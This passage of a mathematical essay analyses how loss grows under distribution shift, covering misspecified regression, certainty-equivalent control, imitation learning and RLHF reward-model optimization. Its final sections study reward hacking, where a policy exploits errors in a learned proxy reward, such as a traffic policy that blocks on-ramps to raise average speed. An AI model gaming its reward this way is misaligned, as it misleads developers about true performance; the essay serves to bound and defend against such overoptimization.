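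Linear classes have a limit of this kind because least squares can enlarge an error only by a bounded factor. *Beyond Least Squares* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2025) shows that the limit depends on the Lebesgue constant $\Lambda$, the greatest factor by which fitting can enlarge the maximum size of a function. If the truth is $\bar f$, a function in the class, plus an error $e$ whose size never exceeds $\varepsilon$, then with unlimited data the fit reproduces $\bar f$ exactly and turns $e$ into an error of at most $\Lambda\varepsilon$. The fitted model is then off by at most $(1+\Lambda)\varepsilon$ at any input, and its squared error is at most $(1+\Lambda)^2\varepsilon^2$ for every Q on the same inputs. For straight lines and uniform inputs, $\Lambda$ is $\tfrac53$. This limit doesn't apply to the two-model class because that class isn't linear.

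Kernel ridge regression is a more flexible linear method. It predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training cases and penalizes functions that vary sharply. With a light penalty it can fit very many patterns, and its effective dimension $d_{\text{eff}}$ is roughly the number it can fit. In *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026), Maran and Szepesvári prove that $\Lambda$ is at most $\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$ if the patterns are bounded by 1. For one-dimensional inputs, they also prove a much smaller upper bound, of order $\ln(1/\tau)$ for a small penalty $\tau$, if the patterns resemble sine waves and the kernel gives less weight to higher frequencies.

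The difference is large when the penalty is small. If the kernel's weights fall as the inverse square of the frequency, a penalty of $10^{-6}$ gives about 40 for $\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$ and 14 for the logarithm. At $10^{-12}$ the values are about 1,250 and 28. The logarithmic bound also has an unspecified constant. These factors multiply $\varepsilon$, so one has to square them before comparing them with $C$. With $m$ input dimensions, the proven bound for products of such kernels grows as the logarithm to the power $2m-1$, which is a much weaker guarantee when $m$ is large.

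Maran and Szepesvári also construct kernels for which $\Lambda$ reaches the order of $\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$, so flexibility alone doesn't determine the amplification. Common kernels don't automatically satisfy the condition on sine waves when the inputs have a limited range, but making the kernel periodic ensures that it holds.

A developer who knows Q can avoid much of the problem with importance weighting, which multiplies each training case's loss by its density ratio. Suppose the parabola's inputs in deployment are uniform between 0 and 1, so that $C$ is only 2. The unweighted line still predicts $\tfrac13$ and still has a loss of 0.089. Weighting the training cases gives the line $x-\tfrac16$, with a loss of 0.0056, a sixteenth as much.

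Weighting matters less when the class contains the truth. *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025) reports earlier proofs that, in that case, unweighted kernel ridge regression learns at the best possible rate if the density ratio is bounded. *Spectral Algorithms under Covariate Shift* (2025) extends this result to a wider family of methods. If the truth lies outside the class, the unweighted fit does not converge to the best approximation in the class for Q.

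*Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (Liu and Guo, 2025) proves convergence for the weighted methods under covariate shift when the truth is too rough to belong to the kernel's class. It handles unbounded density ratios by truncating the largest weights. This misspecification is milder than a fixed $\varepsilon$. Smooth functions can approximate the rough truth arbitrarily closely, so the error goes to zero as data accumulates, whereas the straight line's error on the parabola stays above zero however much data there is.

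### Shifts in some features and not others

Most models have many inputs, and a single $C$ for all of them can greatly overstate how much the loss can grow. Suppose the inputs fall into ten independent groups, and in each group some values become twice as common. The density ratio for all the inputs together can then reach $2^{10}=1024$. But if the model's error depends on only one of the groups, the loss can at most double, because the ratios of the other groups average to 1.

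Misspecification can also make a model depend on a feature that has no effect on the output. Let the truth again be $y=x_1^2$, and give the linear model a second feature $x_2$, equal to $x_1^2$ plus independent noise of variance $\tfrac4{45}$. A linear term in $x_1$ can't represent the curve, so least squares gives $x_2$ a coefficient of $\tfrac12$, which halves the training loss from 0.089 to 0.044. If $x_2$ then rises by $s$ while $x_1$ stays the same, the loss becomes $0.044+s^2/4$. For shifts above 0.42, a linear model without $x_2$ has lower loss. If the model class had contained $x_1^2$, least squares would have given $x_2$ no weight, and the shift would not have changed the loss.

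### Experiments with small models

None of these papers tests amplification on a trained neural network. Amortila and colleagues report no experiments and leave to future work how common the problem is in practice. The closest evidence is in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025), which studies small Bayesian models that select their own training inputs. Each model selects the inputs with the highest expected information, so its training distribution differs from the one it is used on.

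Let $\bar f$ now stand for the best model for Q. Tang and colleagues split the loss on Q into three parts: the squared error of $\bar f$, the squared difference between $\hat f$ and $\bar f$, and twice the average product of that error and that difference. In the two-model example, the parts are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.08, which add up to 0.25. The product is positive because the bad model differs from the good one in the same direction as the good one differs from the truth. When the two have opposite signs, the product is negative and lowers the loss, which Tang and colleagues call de-amplification.

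Their experiments compare several rules for choosing training inputs on three problems: fitting a straight line to data from a quadratic curve, locating sources of sound, and modelling how a drug moves through the body. In all three, the lowest error under misspecification came from a rule that favors inputs that are informative, representative of Q and likely to be de-amplifying. In the sound and drug experiments, this rule also produced the largest measured shift between training and test inputs, so the size of the shift did not determine which rule did best. The experiments do not directly test the $C\varepsilon^2$ bound, because they compare selection rules and do not vary $C$ with everything else held fixed.

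## A controller tuned to a slightly wrong system

A controller is a rule for choosing actions in a system that changes over time, such as the heating in a building. Engineers often fit a model of the system and use the controller that would be optimal if the model were exact. If the model is slightly wrong, the excess loss can be much smaller than the earlier bounds suggest, because the controller is optimal for a system very close to the real one.

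### Why small errors cost little

Let $J(u,\theta)$ be the expected loss of decision $u$ when the system's true parameter is $\theta$, and let $u^*(\theta)$ be the best decision for that parameter. The designer assumes $\theta_0$ and chooses $u^*(\theta_0)$, but the truth is $\theta_0+\Delta$. To find the excess loss, expand $J$ in $u$ around the decision that would have been best for the true system. The first-order term is zero because the slope of $J$ is zero at its minimum. The second-order term is half the curvature $J_{uu}$ times the squared error in the decision. That error is about $-(J_{u\theta}/J_{uu})\Delta$, where the subscripts denote derivatives, so

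$$\text{Regret}\approx\frac{J_{u\theta}^2}{2J_{uu}}\,\Delta^2.$$

For the excess loss to grow with the square of the error, the loss must have two continuous derivatives and positive curvature at its minimum, and the best decision must lie inside the allowed range, not at its edge. With the loss $(u-\theta)^2$, an error of $\Delta$ in $\theta$ produces an excess of exactly $\Delta^2$, so an error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the loss.

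The total loss of the chosen decision usually changes linearly, by about $J_\theta\Delta$. The lowest achievable loss changes by the same amount to first order, so the two changes cancel when one loss is subtracted from the other to get the excess loss.

If the loss is $|u-\theta|$ instead of its square, the excess is $|\Delta|$, so an error of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the loss. The first-order term remains because the loss has a kink at its minimum, where a smooth loss would have zero slope. Li and colleagues' linear bound on excess loss doesn't require smoothness, and it was exact for a loss with such a kink. But noise can smooth out a kink. If the loss is $|u-\theta-w|$ and $w$ is standard normal, the expected loss is smooth in $u$, and the excess is about $0.4\Delta^2$ for small errors. The excess becomes nearly linear only when $\Delta$ is large compared with the noise.

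### A controller with one state

Suppose the state of a system, such as the deviation from a target temperature, follows

$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+u_t+w_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the action and $w_t$ is independent noise with variance 1. Each step costs $x_t^2+u_t^2$, and the loss is the long-run average cost. The best rule has the form $u=-kx$. The state is then multiplied by $a-k$ at each step, and if that factor is between −1 and 1, the variance of the state settles at $1/(1-(a-k)^2)$. The average cost is therefore

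$$J(k,a)=\frac{1+k^2}{1-(a-k)^2}.$$

The designer believes $a=1$. Minimizing the cost gives $k=0.618$ and an average cost of 1.618. If the true coefficient is $1+\Delta$, the same controller multiplies the state by $0.382+\Delta$. The best controller for the true system would have an average cost of $\tfrac12\big(a^2+\sqrt{a^4+4}\big)$, where $a=1+\Delta$.

| Error Δ | Average cost | Rise in cost | Best possible cost | Excess cost |
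|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.618 | 0 | 1.618 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1.699 | 0.081 | 1.693 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 1.800 | 0.182 | 1.774 | 0.026 |
| 0.2 | 2.090 | 0.472 | 1.952 | 0.137 |
| 0.4 | 3.557 | 1.939 | 2.380 | 1.177 |
| 0.6 | 38.7 | 37.0 | 2.904 | 35.8 |
| 0.618 | infinite | infinite | 2.956 | infinite |

For small errors, the loss rises by about $1.45\Delta$. The excess, which is the part of the rise that a designer who knew the true coefficient would have avoided, is about $2.1\Delta^2$. At $\Delta=0.1$ the excess is only 0.026, and most of the rise comes from the system being harder to control.

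Neither approximation predicts the instability at $\Delta=0.618$, where the controller no longer pulls the state back toward zero. Just below that point, the cost is about $0.69/(0.618-\Delta)$, so halving the distance to it doubles the cost. Beyond it, the long-run average cost is infinite, although any finite run has a finite cost. At $\Delta=0.8$, for example, the variance of the state after 50 steps is about 46 million.

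A negative error can lower the cost. At $\Delta=-0.1$, the cost falls to 1.501, with an excess of 0.017. Positive errors are worse by both measures, so the table gives the worst-case curves when the radius limits the size of the error in $a$.

Measuring the shift by KL changes the shape of the curves. The wrong coefficient moves the mean of the next state by $\Delta x$, which adds $\tfrac12\Delta^2x^2$ to the KL at each step. At $\Delta=0.1$, this averages 0.0065 nats per step. Because KL grows as $\Delta^2$, total cost initially grows as the square root of KL, as it did for the classifier, while excess cost grows linearly with KL.

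### Theorems for linear-quadratic control

In the general problem, the state and action are vectors, and matrices $A$ and $B$ determine the next state, $Ax+Bu$ plus noise. Designing the controller as if the estimated matrices were exact is called certainty equivalence. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, prove that if both estimates are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the excess cost is at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2$. The theorem requires:

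- Gaussian noise and an average cost over an infinite horizon.
- Cost matrices that penalize every direction of the state and the action.
- A controllable system, which means that some sequence of actions can move it from any state to any other.
- An $\varepsilon$ small enough that the bound itself is below the variance of the noise.

The proof first shows that the solution of the design equation, and therefore the controller, changes by at most a multiple of $\varepsilon$. It then shows that the system remains stable if this change is small enough. The last step uses an exact formula for the excess cost, which in the one-state example is

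$$J(k,a)-J^*=\frac{(k-k^*)^2\,(1+J^*)}{1-(a-k)^2},$$

where $k^*$ and $J^*$ are the best gain and cost for the true system. At $\Delta=0.1$ the best gain is 0.703 instead of 0.618, and the formula gives 0.026, as in the table. The numerator contains the quadratic law, and the denominator reaches zero when stability is lost.

The earlier result, by Dean and colleagues, was linear in $\varepsilon$ and applied to a different controller, designed to tolerate model error. According to Mania and colleagues, that result's guarantee holds for larger errors than their own. In experiments, Dean and colleagues had already found that the certainty-equivalent controller did better than the robust one when errors were small enough but tolerated less error.

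A later quadratic bound by Simchowitz and Foster has explicit constants, which Lee, Rantzer and Matni (2024), in *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification*, quote. For the one-state system with a true coefficient near 1, the three guarantees work out as follows. (The first row uses the exact sensitivity of the design equation.)

| Result | Excess cost at most | Largest error covered |
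|---|---|---|
| Mania and colleagues | about $2{,}800{,}000\,\varepsilon^2$ | 0.0006 |
| Simchowitz and Foster | about $6{,}700\,\varepsilon^2$ | 0.0017 |
| Dean and colleagues, robust controller | about $42\,\varepsilon$, plus order $\varepsilon^2$ | 0.076 |
| Direct calculation | about $2.1\,\varepsilon^2$ for small $\varepsilon$ | 0.618 |

The theorems establish the exponent, but their constants are far too pessimistic to certify this controller at any error an engineer would worry about. Mania and colleagues write that they preferred a concise expression to the sharpest one. The exponent still affects how much data a designer needs. Estimation error usually falls as $1/\sqrt N$ with $N$ samples, so the excess cost falls as $1/N$ under a quadratic law but only as $1/\sqrt N$ under a linear one.

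### When no model in the class is right

More data brings the excess cost to zero only if the designer's model class contains the true system. Lee and colleagues study a controller that keeps learning while it runs but can only combine a fixed set of basis matrices, which might come from earlier data on similar machines. The misspecification $d$ measures the angle between the space these matrices span and the space that contains the true system.

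Their regret is the excess cost added up over $T$ steps. In one version of the problem, the controller has to add random noise to its actions to learn the system, and the expected regret is at most of order

$$\log^2T+\sqrt T\log T+\sqrt d\,T.$$

In the other version, the system's ordinary noise is enough to identify the unknown parameters, and the bound is of order $\log^2T+d^2T$. In both versions, the last term dominates in long runs, because a permanent model error adds to the loss at every step. Reducing $d$ a hundredfold reduces this term tenfold in the first version and ten-thousandfold in the second. The $d^2$ appears because the first-order term vanishes again, with $d$ as the size of the model error. The $\sqrt d$ arises partly because the algorithm keeps adding exploratory noise with variance of order $\sqrt d$, which also adds to the loss. Lee and colleagues say that some term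 linear in $T$ is unavoidable unless the basis also adapts, but they do not prove that $\sqrt d$ is the best possible coefficient.

They simulated a pole balanced on a moving cart, with linearized dynamics. With exploratory noise and $d=0.05$, the misspecified controller started out better than one that learned everything from scratch but soon fell behind. With $d=0.01$, it stayed ahead for all of the roughly 80,000 steps plotted. Without exploratory noise, controllers with $d$ between 0.10 and 0.20 had much lower regret at first but fell behind later. A controller with $d=0.204$, whose basis came from data on five related carts, did the same.

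### A policy that causes its own shift

In imitation learning, a policy learns which action to take from recordings of an expert, such as a human driver. The simplest method, behavior cloning, trains the policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. One mistake can then take the car to the edge of the road, where the expert never drove and the policy has no training data. The training distribution P comes from the expert's driving and the deployment distribution Q from the policy's own, so the policy's errors determine the size of the shift. (Optimizing a learned reward also makes a policy cause its own shift.)

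Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bounded the damage. Suppose the policy chooses a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while it is still in situations the expert would reach, and a run lasts $T$ steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short derivation. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. In the worst case the policy never recovers and loses all the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. The expected loss is then

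$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)=T-\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\big)\le\min(T,\;\varepsilon T^2).$$

When mistakes are rare, this is about $\tfrac12\varepsilon T^2$. The ceiling is $T$ because a run can't lose more steps than it has. With an error rate of one in a thousand:

| Steps in the run | Expected steps lost, no recovery | Share of the run | Expected steps lost if each mistake costs one step |
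|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.5% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 4.9% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 37% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 9,001 | 90% | 10 |

The bound $\varepsilon T^2$ also follows from total variation, because the policy's run departs from the expert's with probability at most $\varepsilon T$, and a departure adds at most $T$ to the loss.

One remedy is to let the policy act during training and ask the expert for the right action in the situations it reaches. Ross and Bagnell tested this method on the racing game Super Tux Kart and on Mario Bros., and reported better performance. The method needs an expert who is available to answer, so recordings alone are not enough.

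### When longer runs carry no extra penalty

The quadratic law applies when the error per step stays fixed as runs get longer. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) instead fix the number of demonstrations, each a complete run, and find a much weaker dependence on run length.

The reason is simplest when every policy in the class is deterministic and one of them is the expert's. Let $\rho$ be the probability that a wrong policy disagrees with the expert somewhere in a run. It matches all of $n$ demonstrations with probability $(1-\rho)^n\le e^{-\rho n}$. With $|\Pi|$ policies in the class, it follows that with probability $1-\delta$ every policy that fits the data perfectly has

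$$\rho\le\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The bound on $\rho$ does not depend on the length of the run. If the total reward of a run lies between 0 and $R$, the policy loses at most $R\rho$, because it behaves exactly like the expert in all but a fraction $\rho$ of runs. For 1,000 policies, 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta=0.05$, $\rho$ is at most about 1%. A policy with an independent error rate of one in a thousand per step would make a mistake in 63% of thousand-step runs, so the demonstrations would almost certainly expose it.

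Foster and colleagues extend the argument to classes that include random policies. Training then has to minimize the logarithmic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. For a deterministic expert, the lost reward is at most $4R$ times the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions of complete runs, or $8R\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ in terms of data. This bound doesn't depend on run length if the total reward has a fixed range, but it grows linearly with $T$ if every step can earn up to 1, because then $R=T$.

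The penalty returns under other conditions. The table gives the order of the bounds for rewards of up to 1 per step, omitting logarithmic factors and the size of the class.

| Expert and policy class | Lost reward |
|---|---|
| Deterministic expert, same policy at every step | $T/n$ |
| Deterministic expert, separate policy for each step | $T^2/n$ |
| Random expert, same policy at every step | $T/\sqrt n$ |
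| Deterministic expert outside the class, error $\varepsilon$ per step | $T^2/n+T^2\varepsilon$ |

In the second row, a longer run means more to learn because each step has its own policy. In the third, the number of demonstrations needed for a given loss grows as $T^2$, and Foster and colleagues prove that even an interactive expert can't improve on this in general. The last row, for training that counts errors, is Ross and Bagnell's quadratic law. More data can't remove its $T^2\varepsilon$ term, for the same reason that it didn't help the misspecified regressions.

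Foster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate other networks. In Walker2d, a simulated walking figure, and Beamrider, an Atari game, they normalized the reward to a fixed range and varied the length of the run. The lost reward did not rise significantly with length, and in Beamrider it fell slightly. It did rise with length in a third task, where the network had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to a more complex expert, since the norms of the expert network's weights also grew with length. In every task the imitator had the same architecture as the expert, so the policy class was guaranteed to contain the expert, which is not the case when a robot imitates a human.

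### When errors grow exponentially

The argument from perfectly matching policies fails when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel, because a policy can learn the right angle very accurately but will almost never reproduce it exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) quantifies this for functions whose slope is at most 1. From $n$ noiseless samples, a learner can get within about $1/n$ of such a function on average, but the expected share of inputs on which it makes some error stays at 100%. The Hellinger distance between the expert's runs and the policy's is then at its maximum, so the bound of Foster and colleagues gives no useful guarantee.

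Small errors can grow even if the system itself is stable. Simchowitz and colleagues construct two systems, each with a two-part state and its own expert. Each system damps disturbances on its own and remains stable under its expert. After the first step, the first part of the state never moves in the demonstrations, so it's impossible to learn from them how the expert would respond if it did. The demonstrations look identical for the two systems.

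The imitator copies the expert's response to the second part of the state, which cancels a coupling that had kept the first system stable. It must also choose some response $a$ to the first part. With one setting of the construction's parameter, a small error in the first part is multiplied at every step by

$$1.4+a\;\text{ in the first system,}\qquad a-0.9\;\text{ in the second.}$$

The first system is stable only if $a$ is below −0.4, and the second only if $a$ is above −0.1. The best compromise is $a=-0.25$, which multiplies the error by 1.15 per step in one system and −1.15 in the other. An initial error of 0.001 then exceeds 1 after 50 steps. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable, but it would not imitate the expert. A learner that knew the dynamics could choose a response that stabilizes the actual system.

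Their main theorem turns this into a lower bound for any method that learns only from demonstrations and returns a smooth policy, with or without noise that is independent of the state. For some stable system, the loss in use is at least of order

$$\min\!\Big(1.05^{T}\varepsilon_n,\;\frac1{ML^2}\Big),$$

where $\varepsilon_n$ is an error on the expert's situations that some learner can achieve with $n$ demonstrations, and $L$ and $M$ limit the slope and curvature of the policy. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. If $\varepsilon_n$ falls as $1/n$, keeping the bound constant over those extra 100 steps takes about 130 times as many demonstrations. If the system may be unstable without its expert, the factor becomes $2^T$ and the bound applies to every learner, however complex its policy, provided that the state has enough dimensions.

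In simulations of the stable construction, ordinary behavior cloning performed worse when deployed as training continued, even though its error on held-out expert data kept falling. Random actions kept the first part of the state closer to zero than any learned policy did, because the system damps disturbances by itself. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, did better than ordinary cloning. So did policies that execute actions in blocks of four or eight, and their errors did not grow exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues attribute this to the system's stability, which damps errors while a block runs without feedback.

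Varied demonstrations can also prevent the exponential growth, because they show how the expert responds to small deviations, which the demonstrations in the two-system construction do not. The paper proves that if the expert stabilizes the system and its states are spread smoothly in every direction, a smooth cloned policy's loss is at most of order $T$ times its error on the expert's data, once that error is small enough. A follow-up, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), studies both remedies.

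The walking figure in Foster and colleagues' experiments also has continuous actions, but its losses did not grow with the length of the run. This is consistent with the lower bound, which guarantees only that some stable systems behave badly. A developer can't rule out exponential growth just because the policy has a low error on the expert's data. They would also need to know how the system responds to small deviations, or test the policy over full-length runs.

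## A policy optimized against a learned reward

Developers of language models usually can't write down a formula for a good response, so they train a second model, the reward model, to score responses. People compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. The developers then train the language model, called the policy, to produce high-scoring responses. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model is accurate mainly on responses like the ones people compared, which usually come from an earlier version of the policy. Training moves the policy away from those responses, so the policy causes the distribution shift, as it does in imitation learning.

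The direction of this shift makes it worse than its size alone suggests. Training a policy for high scores favors responses that the reward model overrates, along with the ones that are good, whereas patients at a second hospital aren't chosen for having X-rays that a classifier misreads.

Let $r$ be the true reward, $\hat r$ the learned one, and $X=\hat r-r$ the reward error. P is now the distribution of responses under the original or base policy, and Q is their distribution under the optimized policy. Then

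$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r]-\mathbb{E}_P[r]=\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[\hat r]-\mathbb{E}_P[\hat r]\big)-\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[X]-\mathbb{E}_P[X]\big).$$

The first bracket is the improvement the developer measures, and the second is the part of that improvement due to error. If the average score rises by 2 while the average error rises by 3, the average true reward falls by 1. Harm here means a loss of true reward, so the developer needs an upper bound on the second bracket.

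### Two bounds on the average error

Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of $X$ under P, and let $w=q/p$ be the density ratio. The average of $w$ under P is 1, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[X]-\mu=\mathbb{E}_P[(w-1)(X-\mu)]\le\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2(Q\Vert P)}.$$

This holds for every error with finite variance.

The KL bound also needs a limit on the tails. Suppose that $\mathbb{E}_P[e^{t(X-\mu)}]\le e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$ for every $t>0$. A normal distribution satisfies this with equality, and bounded errors satisfy it too, although $\sigma$ may then have to be larger than the standard deviation. For any function $f$, $\mathbb{E}_Q[f]\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)+\ln\mathbb{E}_P[e^f]$. Setting $f=t(X-\mu)$ and dividing by $t$ gives

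$$\mathbb{E}_Q[X]-\mu\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same steps to derive an upper bound on how much true reward a policy can gain.

A Gaussian error $X$ attains the KL bound at every radius. Reweighting each response in proportion to $e^{\lambda X}$ (exponential tilting), as in Lam's worst case for KL, moves the mean error from $\mu$ to $\mu+\lambda\sigma^2$ and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The KL divergence of this shift is $\tfrac12\lambda^2\sigma^2$, so the mean rises by exactly $\lambda\sigma^2=\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. The chi-squared divergence of the same shift is $e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2}-1$.

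| Rise in mean error (equals the KL bound) | KL | Chi-squared | Chi-squared bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5\sigma$ | 0.125 | 0.28 | $0.53\sigma$ |
| $1\sigma$ | 0.5 | 1.7 | $1.3\sigma$ |
| $2\sigma$ | 2 | 54 | $7.3\sigma$ |
| $3\sigma$ | 4.5 | 8,102 | $90\sigma$ |

For Gaussian errors, the chi-squared bound is much too high once the shift is large, but it still works for errors with heavier tails.

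### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that no KL limit can then control the mean. For a heavy-tailed error, any target $M$ and any $\epsilon>0$, some Q has a mean error above $M$ and a KL divergence from P below $\epsilon$. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

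The proof works by making extreme errors slightly more common. For example, if the error exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$ for $x\ge1$, its mean is 1.5 and its standard deviation is 0.87. We then choose a threshold $t$, raise the probability of errors above it to $10/t$, and scale down the probabilities of all other errors.

| Threshold $t$ | Responses above it | Rise in mean error | KL | Chi-squared |
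|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 14.8 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 15.0 | 0.020 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15.0 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

The mean error rises by about 17 standard deviations each time, while the KL divergence goes to zero. If the share above the threshold falls a little more slowly, as $t^{-0.8}$, the mean error grows without limit and KL still goes to zero. The worst-case mean error is therefore infinite at every positive KL radius. Chi-squared grows as KL shrinks, so a limit on chi-squared excludes these policies.

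In this result, "catastrophic" means only that the policy earns an enormous learned reward while its average true reward stays nearly the same as the base policy's. The true reward barely changes because Kwa and colleagues assume that it has light tails and the policy is at almost zero KL. Actual damage requires a heavy-tailed true loss, such as that of a share-trading agent that may occasionally lose a very large sum. The same theorem then applies to the loss itself, so expected loss can be arbitrarily high at arbitrarily small KL.

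If the tails are light, the mean error stays finite at any KL radius and goes to zero with the radius, but it need not grow as the square root of the radius. For an exponentially distributed error with standard deviation 1, tilting the distribution to a mean of $m$ requires a KL divergence of $m-1-\ln m$, so 10 nats can raise the mean by up to 12.6. For a Gaussian error with the same standard deviation, 10 nats can raise it by at most 4.5.

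Training may not find the harmful policies. Kwa and colleagues note that these are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They also prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit.

Independence does much of the work in that result. In their counterexample, the true reward is standard normal. The error is also normal, with a larger variance, when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and it is zero otherwise. Selecting for ever higher scores then picks mediocre responses with large errors, because very good responses are much rarer. (The paper gives 0 as the limit of the average true reward. Direct calculation gives 1, because among the responses with errors, the better ones need slightly less error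 to reach a given score.)

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. On 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model, Starling's scores looked approximately normal. On 30,000 random strings of tokens, the Pythia model's scores did too, but Starling's were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that Starling overrates. A policy that used the best string they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain only 0.02 in average score. This is evidence of light tails in the scores, and more indirectly in the errors, but the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

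### Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling

A cap on the density ratio limits harm without any assumption about tails. Jessica Taylor's quantilizers, which she proposed in 2016, apply such a cap directly. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's responses by score and picks at random from the top share $q$. No response becomes more than $1/q$ times as probable, so for any cost that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{cost}]\le\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_P[\text{cost}].$$

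The same bound capped a classifier's error at $Ce$. If one base response in 10,000 is harmful, a quantilizer with $q=1\%$ produces a harmful one at most 1% of the time, even if the reward model gives harmful responses its highest scores. The guarantee weakens if the base policy produces harmful responses more often or if $q$ is smaller.

Best-of-$n$ sampling has a similar guarantee. The policy writes $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest score. The returned response can belong to a given set only if at least one of the $n$ does, which has at most $n$ times the base probability. So the density ratio never exceeds $n$. If the scores vary continuously, so that no two of the $n$ draws ever tie, the divergences are also known exactly:

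$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n},\qquad \chi^2=\frac{(n-1)^2}{2n-1}.$$

These values are only upper bounds if some responses are likely enough to come up more than once among the $n$. For best-of-16 with continuous scores, KL is $\ln 16 - 15/16 \approx 1.84$ nats, chi-squared is 7.26 and the density ratio reaches 16. The following table gives the rise in the mean error, in standard deviations, when the ranking reflects only error.

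| Best-of-16 | Rise in mean error |
|---|---|
| Gaussian error | 1.77 |
| KL bound, for Gaussian-like tails | 1.92 |
| Heavy-tailed error from the example above | 2.24 |
| Chi-squared bound, for any finite variance | 2.69 |

The Gaussian error comes within 8% of its bound. The heavy-tailed error slightly exceeds that bound, which does not constrain it. The excess is small because best-of-16 can make even the most extreme response at most 16 times as common, whereas the policies in the heavy-tail proof make such responses thousands or millions of times as common.

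### A guarantee from correlation

Designers often choose a proxy because it tracks their goal under ordinary behaviour. In a traffic simulation, for instance, higher average speed usually goes with shorter journeys. But a policy that controls a few cars and maximizes average speed learns to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves freely while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call this reward hacking when the optimized policy earns lower true reward than the base policy.

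Their theorem uses the correlation $\rho$ between true and proxy reward under the base policy. Let $\Delta r$ and $\Delta\hat r$ be the changes in average true and proxy reward, and $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_{\hat r}$ the standard deviations under the base policy. Then

$$\frac{\Delta r}{\sigma_r}\ge\frac1\rho\left(\frac{\Delta\hat r}{\sigma_{\hat r}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(Q\Vert P)}\right).$$

Here, P and Q are occupancy measures, which give the share of time a policy spends in each combination of situation and action, with later steps counting less. The theorem requires a positive correlation, finite variances, and a policy that does only what the base policy sometimes does. It doesn't require independence or light tails.

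The proof rescales both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 under P, then applies the chi-squared bound to the error left after subtracting $\rho$ times the true reward from the proxy. This error has variance $1-\rho^2$, so its mean can rise by at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$.

Suppose $\rho=0.8$ and $\chi^2=1$. A proxy improvement of 0.9 standard deviations then guarantees a true improvement of at least 0.375. If the proxy improves by only 0.5, the lower limit is −0.125, so the policy may have become worse.

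The dividing line, 0.6 in this example, is exact. We can see this by treating $w-1$ and the two rescaled rewards as vectors. The proxy improvement gives the angle between $w-1$ and the proxy, 26° in the first case, and the correlation gives the angle between the two rewards, 37°. The angle between $w-1$ and the true reward is at most the sum, 63°, so the true improvement is at least $\cos 63°$, or about 0.46. This cosine bound is tighter than the earlier bound of 0.375, but both reach zero at a proxy improvement of 0.6, and some pair of rewards attains the cosine bound.

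A developer can use the theorem by training on the proxy reward minus $\sigma_{\hat r}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times the square root of chi-squared. If the result is positive relative to the base policy, the true reward has risen. But for every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where the result is never positive, even though some policy improves both rewards. The developer also has to estimate $\rho$, which depends on the unknown true reward.

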